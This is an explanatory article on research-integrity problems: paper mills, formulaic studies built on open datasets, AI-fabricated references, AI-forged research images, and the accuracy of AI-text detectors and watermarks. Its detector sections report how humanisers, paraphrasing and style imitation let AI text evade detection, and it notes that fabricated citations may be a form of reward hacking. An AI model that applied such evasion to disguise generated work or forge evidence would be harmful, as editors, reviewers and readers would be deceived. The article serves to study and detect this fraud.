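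Renee Hoch, head of publication ethics at PLOS, told Retraction Watch in *Fighting coordinated publication fraud is like 'emptying an overflowing bathtub'* (2025) that PLOS had since tightened its screening. She said Richardson and colleagues had studied PLOS ONE partly because it makes its data public, and that the problems were not specific to the journal. Their other results support this last point. They flagged 53 editors for retractions at ten Hindawi journals, and 84 conferences run by the engineering society IEEE. Seven IEEE conference series had an unusual number of papers with tortured phrases every year they took place. IEEE replied that its preventive measures catch almost all substandard submissions.

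Richardson and colleagues also used PubPeer reports to build a network of papers that shared images. After they removed small clusters, the network had 2,213 papers and 4,188 links, and the largest cluster contained 622 papers. Closely linked papers tended to come out at about the same time from the same publishers. This suggests that a mill uses a bank of images to write a batch of papers and places them together. Richardson argues in *A do-or-die moment for the scientific enterprise* (2025) that mills therefore have fairly open routes into journals, probably with the help of editors, and that publishers are wrong to describe the fakes as having slipped through the cracks. Some of the clustering may come from how sleuths work, since a person who finds one bad paper in a journal is likely to check others there. Journals had withdrawn only 34.1% of the 2,213 papers, although a shared image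 implies that the studies did not happen as described.

Mills also use brokers, who arrange for clients' papers to appear in particular journals. The Academic Research and Development Association (ARDA), an Indian business, lists on its website the journals in which it can guarantee publication. Richardson and colleagues used archived copies of the site to identify 188 journals that ARDA had listed since January 2018. The list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. The database Scopus had indexed 39 of the journals on ARDA's 2020 list and later dropped 13 of them, or a third, compared with 0.5% of its journals overall. Some of the listed journals had published papers far outside their field, including one about roasting hazelnuts in a journal on HIV/AIDS care. In May 2021, ARDA removed a group of journals that Scopus had dropped and soon added new ones.

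To estimate how fast the trade was growing, Richardson and colleagues merged experts' lists of suspected paper-mill articles into a collection of 32,786. The yearly number of these articles doubled every 1.5 years, compared with every 3.3 years for retracted articles and every 15 years for all articles. Journals had retracted 28.7% of the suspected mill papers that the group could trace in a public database, and the group projects that the share will end up at around 25%.

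These figures cover only fraud that somebody has reported. Richardson and colleagues say that experts believe the vast majority of mill papers remain undetected, that their data probably underrepresent many fields and journals, and that changes in detection effort may create false trends. They also can't always tell a commercial mill from an informal ring of colleagues. A comparison of six fields of RNA biology partly addresses the concern about uneven scrutiny. Journals corrected between 1.5% and 2.5% of papers in all six, which suggests that readers examined them about equally. Yet the retraction rate was about 0.1% for work on the gene-editing tool CRISPR and peaked at around 4% for work on long noncoding RNAs, so some fields probably contain more fraud than others. The comparison doesn't show how much of the growth over time is real and how much comes from better searching.

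In *Identifying Fabricated Networks within Authorship-for-Sale Enterprises* (2024), researchers looked for suspicious networks of authors, assuming that mill papers tend to cite other mill papers. They checked the result by comparing how often the networks' papers and random sets of papers from the same period appeared in the screener's lists.

### When an AI writes each paper afresh

Of the signs used to detect paper mills, tortured phrases are the least useful for catching AI-generated work. They come from software that swaps words without regard to their meaning, whereas a modern language model can paraphrase fluently. In *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025) had chatbots rewrite published health papers into three new manuscripts, changed the groups of participants and the numbers slightly, and tidied up the output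 by hand. Each manuscript took about two hours, and none contained tortured phrases. The plagiarism checker iThenticate found an overall similarity of between 14% and 26%, with no single source accounting for more than 5%, the level that the group treated as a possible red flag. Three manuscripts are a small sample, but a mill would need only a few such successes to drop its old word-swapping software.

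Statistical comparisons with past fakes may also become less effective over time. In a BMJ study, researchers developed a machine-learning model that identifies cancer papers resembling known paper-mill products, according to KFF's *How AI Can Both Detect and Enable Fraudulent Research*. Such a model depends on examples of past paper-mill papers, so it could miss papers written in a new way.

Images are a less clear-cut case. An image that an AI generates from scratch has no earlier copy to match, but a forger may prefer to start from a real one. In *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes* (2026), Luo, Tang and colleagues prompted ChatGPT Images 2.0 to alter 52 published images of western blots and of tumours grown in laboratory animals, reversing the apparent result while keeping the look of the original. They showed the originals and the forgeries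 to 24 researchers with doctorates, who were right 50.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. The best of three commercial detectors scored 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gosselin (2025), in *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers*, had already found that free detectors were unreliable on blots that ChatGPT created.

Luo and colleagues used only two types of image and only forgeries that had come out well, so their result is a worst case. They also did not try to trace the forgeries to their sources. One of their prompts told the model to preserve the background, and Christopher identified the mills in 2018 by their identical backgrounds. Matching software might still connect such a forgery with the published original or other forgeries of the same picture, but someone would have to test that.

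Checks on gene sequences should work better against AI-generated papers, since they don't rely on finding reused material. An AI that invents a sequence will probably produce one that matches the wrong gene or none at all. A careful forger can avoid this by having the AI look up the correct sequence.

Tests of editors, dates and author networks ignore the text, so they work equally well whether a person or an AI wrote it, but they need many papers that involve the same people. A researcher who generates one paper with a chatbot and sends it to an ordinary editor leaves no such pattern, but one who generates a hundred may. Medical journals have noticed this with letters to the editor, which are short and easy to generate. *The crisis of manufactured scholarship* cites an analysis that found a 376% increase, after AI tools became widespread, in authors who published ten or more letters in their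 first year. In extreme cases, one person produced dozens or hundreds of letters within months, on subjects as different as tropical medicine and neurosurgery.

### The same study, over and over

A mill that has an AI write every paper from scratch may still reuse the same study design. This reuse can be easy to see in papers based on open health data. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) interviews and examines about 10,000 Americans in each two-year cycle. Anyone can download the results, and free software extracts them automatically. The survey has several hundred variables, so a researcher can test whether a measurement and a disease occur together, write up the association, and repeat this with another pair.

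In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) searched titles for the survey's name together with words such as "association". They found 341 papers that each linked a single factor to a health condition. An average of four a year appeared between 2014 and 2021, followed by 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October.

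Each paper could look sound by itself, but the weakness appeared when Suchak and colleagues read them as a group. They found 28 papers that each reported a different factor associated with depression. Anyone who tests enough factors will find some associations by chance, so statisticians require stronger evidence as the number of tests rises. When Suchak and colleagues corrected for this across the 28 results, only 13 remained statistically significant. Many authors also used only some of the available survey years, without a clear reason. This lets a researcher try different periods until a result appears, though it doesn't prove that anyone did.

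The surge also does not prove that AI wrote these papers. It began around the time of ChatGPT's release, and Suchak and colleagues suspect AI-assisted production, but they did not test the text for it. Ready-made code for analysing the survey would also have made such papers quicker to produce. The share of papers with a primary author in China rose from 2 of 25 in 2014–2020 to 292 of 316 in 2021–2024, which may partly reflect career incentives there. Suchak and colleagues say they do not mean to attribute individual papers to mills, and that some of the associations are of real interest.

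Maupin and colleagues looked for more specific repetition, in which different papers analyse the same factor and the same disease in the same national population. They matched pairs of factors and diseases in titles, then read the titles and abstracts. Of 3,465 NHANES papers on a list of common topics, 411 were redundant in this sense. Six papers in one year reported on the link between chronic kidney disease and a score for diet and lifestyle. The number of redundant papers rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. The 411 papers appeared in 112 journals. Many authors had submitted their versions at nearly the same time, so editors couldn't have found the others in print. In other cases an earlier version was already available, sometimes in the same journal.

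Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, extended the search to 36 health datasets. For each dataset with enough papers, they forecast publication counts for 2023 to 2025 from those for 2014 to 2022, and looked for datasets whose 2025 total was well above the forecast. They found nine, including NHANES, the UK Biobank and the US database of side effects from medicines. These nine yielded 23,005 papers in 2025, 11,577 more than forecast. Titles had also become more alike. Among papers using one database of US death records, the share with "trends" in the title rose from 20% in 2022 to 69% in 2025.

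Their method gives an early warning, but it can't identify which papers are bad. A dataset may attract more research for good reasons, such as the UK Biobank's release of new data. Spick and colleagues add that they can't easily distinguish a mill from many individuals using chatbots separately. They also report that these papers typically lack tortured phrases, possibly because mills have adapted. A screener that looks for such phrases would therefore miss most of the surge.

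In response, PLOS and Frontiers announced that they would no longer consider studies based on NHANES alone, as Ide and Nakayama report in *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* (2026). This spares editors from deciding who or what wrote a manuscript, but also turns away some honest work. Maupin and colleagues suspect that such bans have sent weak submissions elsewhere without reducing their number. The *Journal of Global Health* instead publishes guidelines for reporting analyses of open data and asks authors to explain several aspects of their study. *Beyond “Epidemiological Alchemy” in the Era of Open Data and Generative AI* points out that an AI can write those explanations too.

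## Which errors give AI-written papers away?

Readers of a single chatbot-generated paper have only the paper itself as evidence. Sometimes that is enough, because some authors who do not declare AI use also fail to proofread the output. Readers can find the resulting errors without detection software, by reading the paper or looking things up, but some errors are much stronger evidence of AI use than others.

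### Chatbot phrases left in the text

The words "Regenerate response" gave away the *Physica Scripta* paper because no author would write them in an article about equations. Other leftovers come from a chatbot's replies. In 2024 the introduction to an article on lithium batteries in Elsevier's *Surfaces and Interfaces* began "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic". The same year, a case report in *Radiology Case Reports* contained an apology for having no access to patient data, "as I am an AI language model". Anyone can search for such phrases, and Academ-AI, an online collection of suspected cases, records many of them. The searcher still has to read each result, because papers about chatbots quote the same phrases legitimately.

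A leftover chatbot phrase proves that someone pasted AI output into the manuscript, but not how much, since one pasted paragraph can leave the same trace as a wholly generated paper. The phrase's position can help show which part was generated. An unedited opening line suggests that AI drafted the introduction, but it is not evidence about the experiments. An apology about patient data is more worrying because it suggests that the author asked a chatbot to discuss the patient.

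A leftover phrase, such as a button label, usually settles the narrower question of whether the authors disclosed their AI use, because an editor can check the paper for a declaration. But authors can remove the phrase in seconds, and someone who proofreads once or uses an AI tool built into a word processor leaves no button label behind. Leftover phrases therefore expose the least careful authors, and counting them does not show how many others used the same tools.

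### Impossible figures and tables

In February 2024 *Frontiers in Cell and Developmental Biology* published a review of sperm stem cells with a drawing of a rat that had absurdly large genitals. Its labels included the meaningless word "testtomcels". Readers ridiculed the figure online, and the publisher retracted the article within days. The article credited the image generator Midjourney, but the journal's checks still failed to stop the figure.

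Garbled labels were typical of image generators at that time. Newer ones make fewer such mistakes, and in the experiment by Luo and colleagues, researchers could not tell images altered by ChatGPT from the originals. Nonsense labels are still good evidence of AI, but their absence is no evidence against it.

Some tables contain impossible numbers that only arithmetic reveals. In 2016 Nick Brown, who found the hidden instruction to reviewers, and James Heathers, the critic of Hindawi, described a check they called the GRIM test. It applies when each participant gives a whole-number answer, such as a rating from 1 to 7. The total must also be a whole number, so the mean can take only certain values. With 28 participants, a total of 97 gives a mean of 3.46 and a total of 98 gives 3.50, so a table that reports 3.47 contains an error.

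Brown and Heathers could apply the test to 71 psychology articles, and around half of these contained at least one impossible mean. All the articles predated ChatGPT, so people evidently produce impossible means without AI, through typing errors, unreported missing answers or invention. A chatbot that makes up a table as text may also produce them, because it has no data to calculate from. But a model that can run code can invent a set of answers and calculate the means from them, and the resulting table will pass the test. An impossible mean is a good reason to ask the author for the data, whether a person or a chatbot produced it.

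### References to works that do not exist

Fabricated references are easier to check than figures or tables, because a cited work either exists or does not. According to *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot that answers without searching a database predicts likely words, and so combines the names of real researchers, a plausible title and a well-known journal or conference into a reference that looks right.

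A reader can usually check a reference in a few minutes by searching for its exact title and opening its identifier. The identifier is often a DOI (a permanent link to a paper) or a number in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. If the title turns up nowhere and the identifier opens a paper on another subject, the reference is very probably fabricated.

A failed software search does not prove that a reference is invalid. Xu and colleagues ran an automatic checker on 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight conferences and journals in AI and computer security. A team of 16 people spent about a month checking the 2,530 references it flagged and confirmed 739 (29%) as definitely invalid.

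If a person confirms that a cited source does not exist, the reference is strong evidence of careless work, because an author who had tried to open the source before submission would have discovered the problem. Reviewers rarely make up for the author's failure to check. In a survey by Xu and colleagues with 94 valid responses, 76.7% of reviewers said they do not thoroughly check references.

The same reference is weaker evidence that an AI wrote the paper, because people cited nonexistent sources long before chatbots existed. *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (aarontay, 2025) cites an estimate by Simkin and Roychowdhury that only about 20% of authors read the works they cite. The rest probably copy entries from other papers' reference lists, along with any mistakes. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 41.5% of authors admitted to copying ready-formatted entries without checking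 them. An author who does this today may copy a reference that a chatbot invented for somebody else.

A chatbot that invented some of a paper's references may have contributed little else to it. Retraction Watch's *Librarian finds preposterous number of fake references* (2026) describes a psychologist who said she had worked on her paper for five years and kept her sources in a reference manager. She used AI and other tools while redrafting, and said that each refinement introduced invented references. She deleted some, kept others to verify later, and then accidentally submitted the wrong version. This is her own account, but it is plausible, and the process she describes would produce a paper with human research, mostly human arguments and a partly fictional bibliography.

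### The *Lancet* audit

In a letter to *The Lancet* in May 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues reported an audit of 2.47 million papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. They checked 97.1 million references and identified 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one paper in 2,828 had fabricated references in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The sharpest increase began in mid-2024.

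The audit looked for references whose identifier leads to a different paper from the one cited. A mismatch can have an innocent cause, such as an abbreviated title, so the team used an AI to separate innocent mismatches from fabrications and validated this step on 500 records. Ella Flemyng, head of editorial policy and research integrity at Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the letter left out considerable detail about the method.

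Her concern matters because only about one reference in 24,000 in this material is fabricated. A system that wrongly condemned one genuine reference in 100,000 would produce about 970 false accusations, nearly a quarter of the total. How well the validation would detect such errors depends on which references the team checked. Checking 500 that the AI had flagged would show how many accusations were right, but 500 picked at random from the whole archive would probably not include a single fabrication.

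The audit also left out references without a working identifier, which made up 23% of the total, according to a reader's comment under the Retraction Watch article. The reader suspected that many of the most blatant fakes were among them. The comment also described a 2025 materials science article, outside the audit's scope, with at least nine invented references, one of which listed "J. Doe" and "J. Smith" as authors. The reader searched for other references containing both placeholder names and found more than 300 other suspicious articles. Nobody has published a check of these, but the search shows that readers need few tools to look for suspicious papers.

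At the time of the February 2026 audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the 2,810 papers. This shows that fabricated references seldom come to light on their own. The figure doesn't measure how often challenges fail, because most of the papers may not have been challenged, and some were only weeks old.

Spot checks often miss fabricated references because most of the affected papers contain very few. Topaz told Retraction Watch that 91% had only one or two, and that many were probably honest mistakes by authors who had not verified an AI's output. If two of a paper's 40 references are fabricated, a reader who checks five at random has a 24% chance of finding at least one. In the worst example Topaz mentioned, 18 of 30 references appeared to be fabricated, and five random checks would succeed more than 99% of the time.

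### Counting the excess

The *Lancet* audit classified references one by one. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead estimated how many more references than usual cannot be traced to a source. They studied 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central and three archives of preprints (papers posted before peer review): arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science).

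Zhao and colleagues first searched for each title in two large databases, allowing for small spelling differences. This matched 95.1% of the references. They then used a language model to remove references to non-academic sources, such as news articles, and to correct titles that the software had extracted badly. After a second search, 1.54% remained unmatched, and they looked for these in Google Scholar. Google Scholar creates entries from the reference lists of other papers, so an invented work can appear there just because somebody cited it. Zhao and colleagues therefore required at least three such mentions before accepting that a work existed.

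Some genuine references fail every search, for example because no database covers the journal. Zhao and colleagues treated the failure rate before ChatGPT as the normal level of such errors and attributed the rise since then to AI:

excess rate = unmatched rate now − unmatched rate in November 2022

They estimated this excess with a regression that also adjusted for the journals the references named. By August 2025 it was 0.21% of references in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN. Multiplying each month's rate by that month's number of references gives an estimated total of 146,932 for 2025. This total is partly a forecast, because the data stop in August and they projected the remaining months with an exponential curve.

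The evidence that AI caused the excess is indirect but fairly good. The rate was stable until late 2022. Within arXiv, subfields with more signs of AI-assisted writing also had more excess references (a correlation of 0.44, or 0.36 with another measure of AI use), and the same pattern held for individual papers. The steepest rise came in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Zhao and colleagues suggest this reflects the arrival of AI search and research assistants, which collect references automatically. If so, many of these authors may have used AI to find sources but written the text themselves.

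The method also gives a way to estimate how likely it is that an AI invented a particular missing reference:

probability = excess rate ÷ (excess rate + baseline rate)

Suppose 0.2% of references led nowhere before ChatGPT and 0.5% do now. The excess is 0.3%, so the probability is 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 60%. Real data give very different answers depending on how strictly researchers define a false reference. At the conferences and journals that Xu and colleagues studied, 0.89% of papers from 2020–2024 had an invalid reference and 1.61% did in 2025, so the excess makes up only about 45% of the 2025 cases. In the *Lancet* audit, the rate rose from one paper in 2,828 to one in 277, so the excess makes up about 90% of cases. Both baselines include some time after ChatGPT's release, so the true shares are probably higher. None of these figures can settle an individual case, because they leave out everything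 else in the paper.

### Why the two estimates differ

Zhao and colleagues' estimate is far higher than the *Lancet* audit's. Even in the archive with the smallest increase, the share of papers with at least one AI-invented reference rose by about two percentage points, or one paper in 50. The *Lancet* audit's figure for 2025 is one in 458. The preprint archives, especially SSRN, account for part of the gap, but a gap remains in PubMed Central, which both teams studied.

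The main reason is probably that references invented by a chatbot often have no working identifier, and the *Lancet* audit did not examine such references. Zhao and colleagues could include them because they searched by title. They excluded references without a title, 18.2% of the total (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*), but this probably missed fewer fabrications than the *Lancet* audit's exclusion did, since a chatbot normally supplies a title.

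Topaz and colleagues called a reference fabricated only when they were confident that it was. Zhao and colleagues estimated a total without judging each reference, so their figure includes cases that nobody could prove. It may also include references that were not invented, such as real works whose titles an AI garbled, or a growing number of citations to sources that the databases do not cover. To test this, eight students searched by hand for 100 unmatched references from each archive. The share they judged nonexistent broadly agreed with the estimates.

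The *Lancet* audit is therefore better evidence about named papers, but its total is probably much too low. Zhao and colleagues' estimate is a better guide to the size of the problem, but it does not identify any paper that a challenger could take to an editor. In April 2026, a third analysis, by *Nature* and the company Grounded AI, suggested a similar scale, estimating that tens of thousands of 2025 publications may contain invalid AI-generated references.

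### What moderators, journals and cited authors notice

Zhao and colleagues also examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. In August 2025, these contained invented references at 4.5 times the rate of accepted papers. The moderators do not audit reference lists, so they were presumably reacting to other signs of poor work. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of the invented references passed moderation.

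Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions and estimated that 85.3% of the invented references survived. Editors, reviewers and authors therefore rarely corrected the reference lists of papers that journals accepted. The sample contains only published papers, so it does not show how many papers journals rejected. Of the 9,245 preprints with unmatched references, 3,992 had appeared elsewhere by December 2025. Journals may have rejected some of the others because a reviewer noticed the references, though many were probably still under review.

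Researchers can also notice invented works that carry their names. Cabanac discovered a false citation to his own work, and Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, found himself listed as author of a nonexistent paper. Both investigate bad research for a living or close to it, so they were more likely than most to follow it up. But they may not be unusual in having their names used. Zhao and colleagues found that real researchers named in invented references have on average 68.8% more publications than those named in comparable genuine ones. Chatbots tend to attribute invented papers to prominent people, who have a reputation to protect and will often know at once that they did not write the paper.

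### Newer models invent fewer references

In 2023 Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews and tried to find every work it cited. With GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, 55% of the citations were fake. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports that 18% were fake with GPT-4 in the same study. Improvement since then has been uneven. Tech.co's *Study* (2025) describes a test at Deakin University in which ChatGPT wrote six reviews on mental health and invented 35 of its 176 citations, or about 20%. Only 77 were both real and accurate.

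Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, tested whether 50 well-known findings about language models still hold. When they sent Walters and Wilder's prompts to recent models, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented citations, though some other models still did. Queen and Zou classify the 2023 finding as expired, meaning that the effect has fallen to a fifth of its original size or less across the trend. The rate began at 55%, so it could still be as high as 11% under this definition. The best models do better than that, and Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, describes the current frontier as at or approaching zero.

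Models did much worse on a harder test. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models to supply it. Of the 24,518 responses, 55.4% were fabricated. The five models released in 2026 still fabricated 35.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, partly because it declined to answer about half the time. It fabricated 21.3% of the answers it did give.

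The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. A model writing a review can choose works that it can cite accurately. Topaz and colleagues instead asked for a source to fit a particular sentence, and in 50 of the 69 passages the original reference was itself fabricated, so a suitable paper may not have existed. They also tested the models without web search, and the newest dated from May 2026, before those that Queen and Zou singled out. An author who asks an up-to-date chatbot with search to write a review will probably get real references, but one who asks an older or cheaper model to support a claim already written may well not.

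This second way of working may partly explain why fabricated references kept increasing in print while the models improved. Many more people were using AI, not all of them used the best models, and papers often take months to appear. The *Lancet* audit ended in February 2026, so it could not show any effect of models released that autumn.

Better models won't fix the fabricated references in papers already published, and a challenger can check those references at any time without access to the author's data or chat history. Topaz told Retraction Watch that the "damage is already done". But finding one fabricated reference does not lead to others in the way that a duplicated image leads to a paper mill's other papers. When Topaz and colleagues gave models the passages that had once held a fabricated reference, the models almost never reproduced it and usually invented a different one.

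Readers will find fewer errors in future papers, partly because models will improve and partly because publishers will catch errors first. A Taylor & Francis spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the publisher returns manuscripts with concerning references to their authors and usually rejects those with more than a small proportion of them. PLOS is exploring screening across all its journals, and arXiv now threatens a one-year ban for unchecked AI output, according to The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*. Screening protects readers from false sources, but it also lets authors replace the bad entries, after which the published paper may carry no sign that an AI supplied them. A clean reference list will therefore be poor evidence that a person wrote the paper.

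A subtler error is citing a real paper with invented co-authors, which the models often did in the test by Topaz and colleagues. Among references that led to the right paper, 97.1% had the correct journal but only 51.7% had the correct full author list. A reader can check the author list as easily as the title, and a correct first author followed by the wrong co-authors is hard to explain as a typing error. Models that copy the whole record from a database will not make this mistake.

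Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, thinks inaccurate or biased AI-generated citations to real works are a bigger problem than invented ones. Checking whether a real paper supports the claim attached to it requires opening the source and understanding both papers, which takes far longer than searching for a title. Human authors also misrepresent their sources, so a misused reference is weaker evidence of AI than an invented one.

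## Can detection software support an accusation?

An author can correct the references and delete stray chatbot phrases, but the wording remains. AI-text detectors estimate from that wording alone whether an AI wrote the paper. The best of them now make very few mistakes on text that is entirely human or entirely generated. They are much less reliable on human drafts that an AI has polished, a use that many rules allow. Detectors provide evidence about AI authorship, not fraud, because they cannot tell whether a paper's data are real.

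### How detectors work

Some detectors measure how predictable the words are. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, so software can run a finished text through a model and record the probability, p, of each word that actually appears. Perplexity combines these probabilities into one number:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

If every word had a probability of one in five, the perplexity would be 5, and at one in 50 it would be 50. Chatbots tend to choose likely words, so low perplexity suggests AI, but a person who writes in simple, conventional phrases also scores low. Some newer tools, such as the free program Binoculars, compare the probabilities from two models to adjust for how predictable the subject makes any text.

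Other detectors are classifiers. The developer collects human texts, has chatbots write a counterpart to each one, and trains a neural network to tell the two apart. Pangram's detector works this way. According to the research group Epoch AI, Pangram credits its low false positive rate to repeated retraining on the human texts that are hardest to classify. Originality.ai also sells a classifier, while GPTZero relies on perplexity and how much perplexity varies through a text.

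Both methods produce a score without help from the company whose chatbot the author used, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a text counts as AI-written. A higher threshold means fewer false accusations but more missed AI text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, suggest that an institution decide the highest false positive rate it will tolerate, then compare how much AI text each tool catches within that limit.

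### Watermarks need the maker's help

A watermark is a hidden pattern that a chatbot puts into its text. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the company's method. When several next words would do equally well, a model normally picks one using a random number. A watermarked model instead derives that number from a secret key and the previous few words. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can check whether the word choices match the key.

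Watermark tests give clearer results on longer texts. As a simplified example, suppose ordinary text matches the key at half of these word choices and watermarked text matches at 70%. Ordinary text would reach 14 matches out of 20 by chance about 6% of the time, but would reach 140 out of 200 less than once in ten million times. AI proofreading leaves little trace of the watermark because the person chose nearly all the words.

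Since August 2026, EU law has required AI providers to mark generated text. Anthropic now marks the output of its current models worldwide, and OpenAI set out its plans in October in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI's own tests detected about 80% of 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) at a target false-positive rate of 1%. Changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17%.

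Anyone challenging a work also depends on the AI company to detect its mark. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a detector in private preview, open to eligible organisations such as regulators, fact-checkers, independent researchers and educational bodies. OpenAI considers applications from research and academic institutions case by case. A sleuth might qualify as an independent researcher, but cannot paste a suspicious paper into a public checker.

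Even a clear match does not prove that Claude was the original author. Anthropic warns that a watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited, and that a translation by Claude carries the mark even if a person wrote the original. The absence of a mark does not prove that a person wrote the text, since the author may have used an older model or another company's, or rewritten the output.

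### How accurate are the best tools?

Jabarian and Imas tested detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, novels and résumés, and on matching passages by four AI models. They chose each tool's threshold to suit the same passages, which makes the tools look more accurate than they would on new text. Epoch AI tested the detector versions available in June 2026 at their default settings. Its 495 human passages, of about 500 words each, came from 99 authors and predated ChatGPT. Three leading models wrote 594 passages, half from a brief prompt and half from five samples of an author's work and an instruction to imitate the style.

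Two other tests used academic writing. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), Saha, Juneja and colleagues started with 3,499 peer reviews from 2017 or earlier and had AI models write or polish reviews of the same papers. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrite 642 abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, about half from 2013–15 and half from 2023–25.

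| Text | Test | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human text wrongly flagged** | | | | |
| Everyday genres | Jabarian and Imas | 0–0.8% | 0–2.4% | 0–2.2% |
| Blogs, fiction, science | Epoch AI | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Peer reviews | Saha and colleagues | 0% | 1% | not tested |
| Abstracts, 2013–15 | Karr and colleagues | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| **AI text missed** | | | | |
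| Everyday genres | Jabarian and Imas | 0–2% | 0–7% | 0–4.5% |
| Brief prompt | Epoch AI | 0% | 1% | 0.3% |
| Imitating an author | Epoch AI | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| Imitating a scientist | Epoch AI | 25% | 24% | 29% |
| Peer reviews by newer models | Saha and colleagues | 1–3% | 4% | not tested |
| Abstracts generated from the article | Karr and colleagues | 3% | 15–16% | not tested |

A detector that makes no errors on 495 passages could still have a true error rate of up to about 0.6%. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested Pangram 4 on a larger sample, 20,100 web pages from an early control period when AI text should have been rare or absent, and Pangram flagged two. This matches the company's own figure of one in 10,000, though the rate may differ for research papers.

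Free tools do much worse. RoBERTa, an older classifier, wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of the human passages in Jabarian and Imas's test, depending on the genre. Fast-DetectGPT, the best free tool that Saha and colleagues tried, missed about 30% of reviews generated by newer models. Anyone who accuses an author based on a detector's result therefore needs to name the tool and version.

How the accuser interprets the output also matters. Pangram and GPTZero can label a text "AI", "human" or "mixed". GPTZero's false positive rate rose tenfold when *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) counted mixed labels as AI use and also accepted the tool's low-confidence verdicts.

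Detectors miss more AI text when the author makes some effort to disguise it. Epoch AI gave the models it tested only five writing samples, and they evaded each detector about a quarter of the time in scientific writing. Gemini did best, evading Pangram in 16 of 33 scientific passages. For passages under 50 words, Jabarian and Imas found Pangram still reliable but considered GPTZero and Originality.ai unsuitable. Pangram 4 caught only 71% of AI text in languages other than English on one set of benchmarks.

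Flag rates also differ between fields. Among abstracts from 2023–25, Pangram flagged 2% in chemistry and 27% in theology. Karr and colleagues treat such differences as a sign that detectors make more errors in some fields than in others, partly because texts with long and academic words tend to score higher. But Pangram flagged none of the political science and theology abstracts from 2013–15, so much of the gap may come from greater AI use in those fields.

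### Paraphrasing

"Humanisers" are programs that reword AI text so that detectors won't recognise it. Test results vary on how well they work. Jabarian and Imas found that the detector Pangram still caught nearly all the AI text after a humaniser called StealthGPT had reworded it. Saha and colleagues used another humaniser, Undetectable AI, on generated reviews. Pangram labelled all of the reviews "AI" before the rewording, but only 45% "AI" and 48% "mixed" afterwards. Karr and colleagues used the same humaniser on abstracts, and more than 96% of the AI versions then went undetected by both Pangram and GPTZero.

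Abstracts are shorter than reviews, and the companies update both detectors and humanisers, which may explain part of the difference. Karr and colleagues did not check whether the reworded abstracts kept their scientific meaning. Still, an author who spends a few minutes on evasion has a fair chance of success, so a "human" verdict is weak evidence that a person wrote the paper.

### Writers who are not native speakers of English

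The best-known criticism of detectors comes from a 2023 study in which Liang and colleagues tested seven of them. The tools wrongly flagged more than half of the essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL English test, but almost none of those by American eighth-graders (*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, 2025). The misclassified essays had low perplexity because their writers used a narrower range of words. When the researchers had ChatGPT make the vocabulary more like a native speaker's, the tools flagged far fewer essays.

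Newer evidence shows that the problem depends on the tool. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 free detectors on manuscripts that non-native researchers had sent to an editing company between 2018 and 2022. Four tools that use simple measures of predictability flagged almost every manuscript, while Binoculars and three others flagged fewer than 1%. Jeong works for the editing company. The study had no native speakers' manuscripts for comparison, so it measures errors on non-native researchers' writing but doesn't show whether the tools make more errors on it than on native speakers' writing.

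The study also compared each manuscript with a version revised by a professional human editor. Editing raised the false positive rate of Fast-DetectGPT from 25% to 32% but lowered that of MAGE, a classifier, from 17% to 8%. Both versions had the same author and content, so the changes in scores must have come from style.

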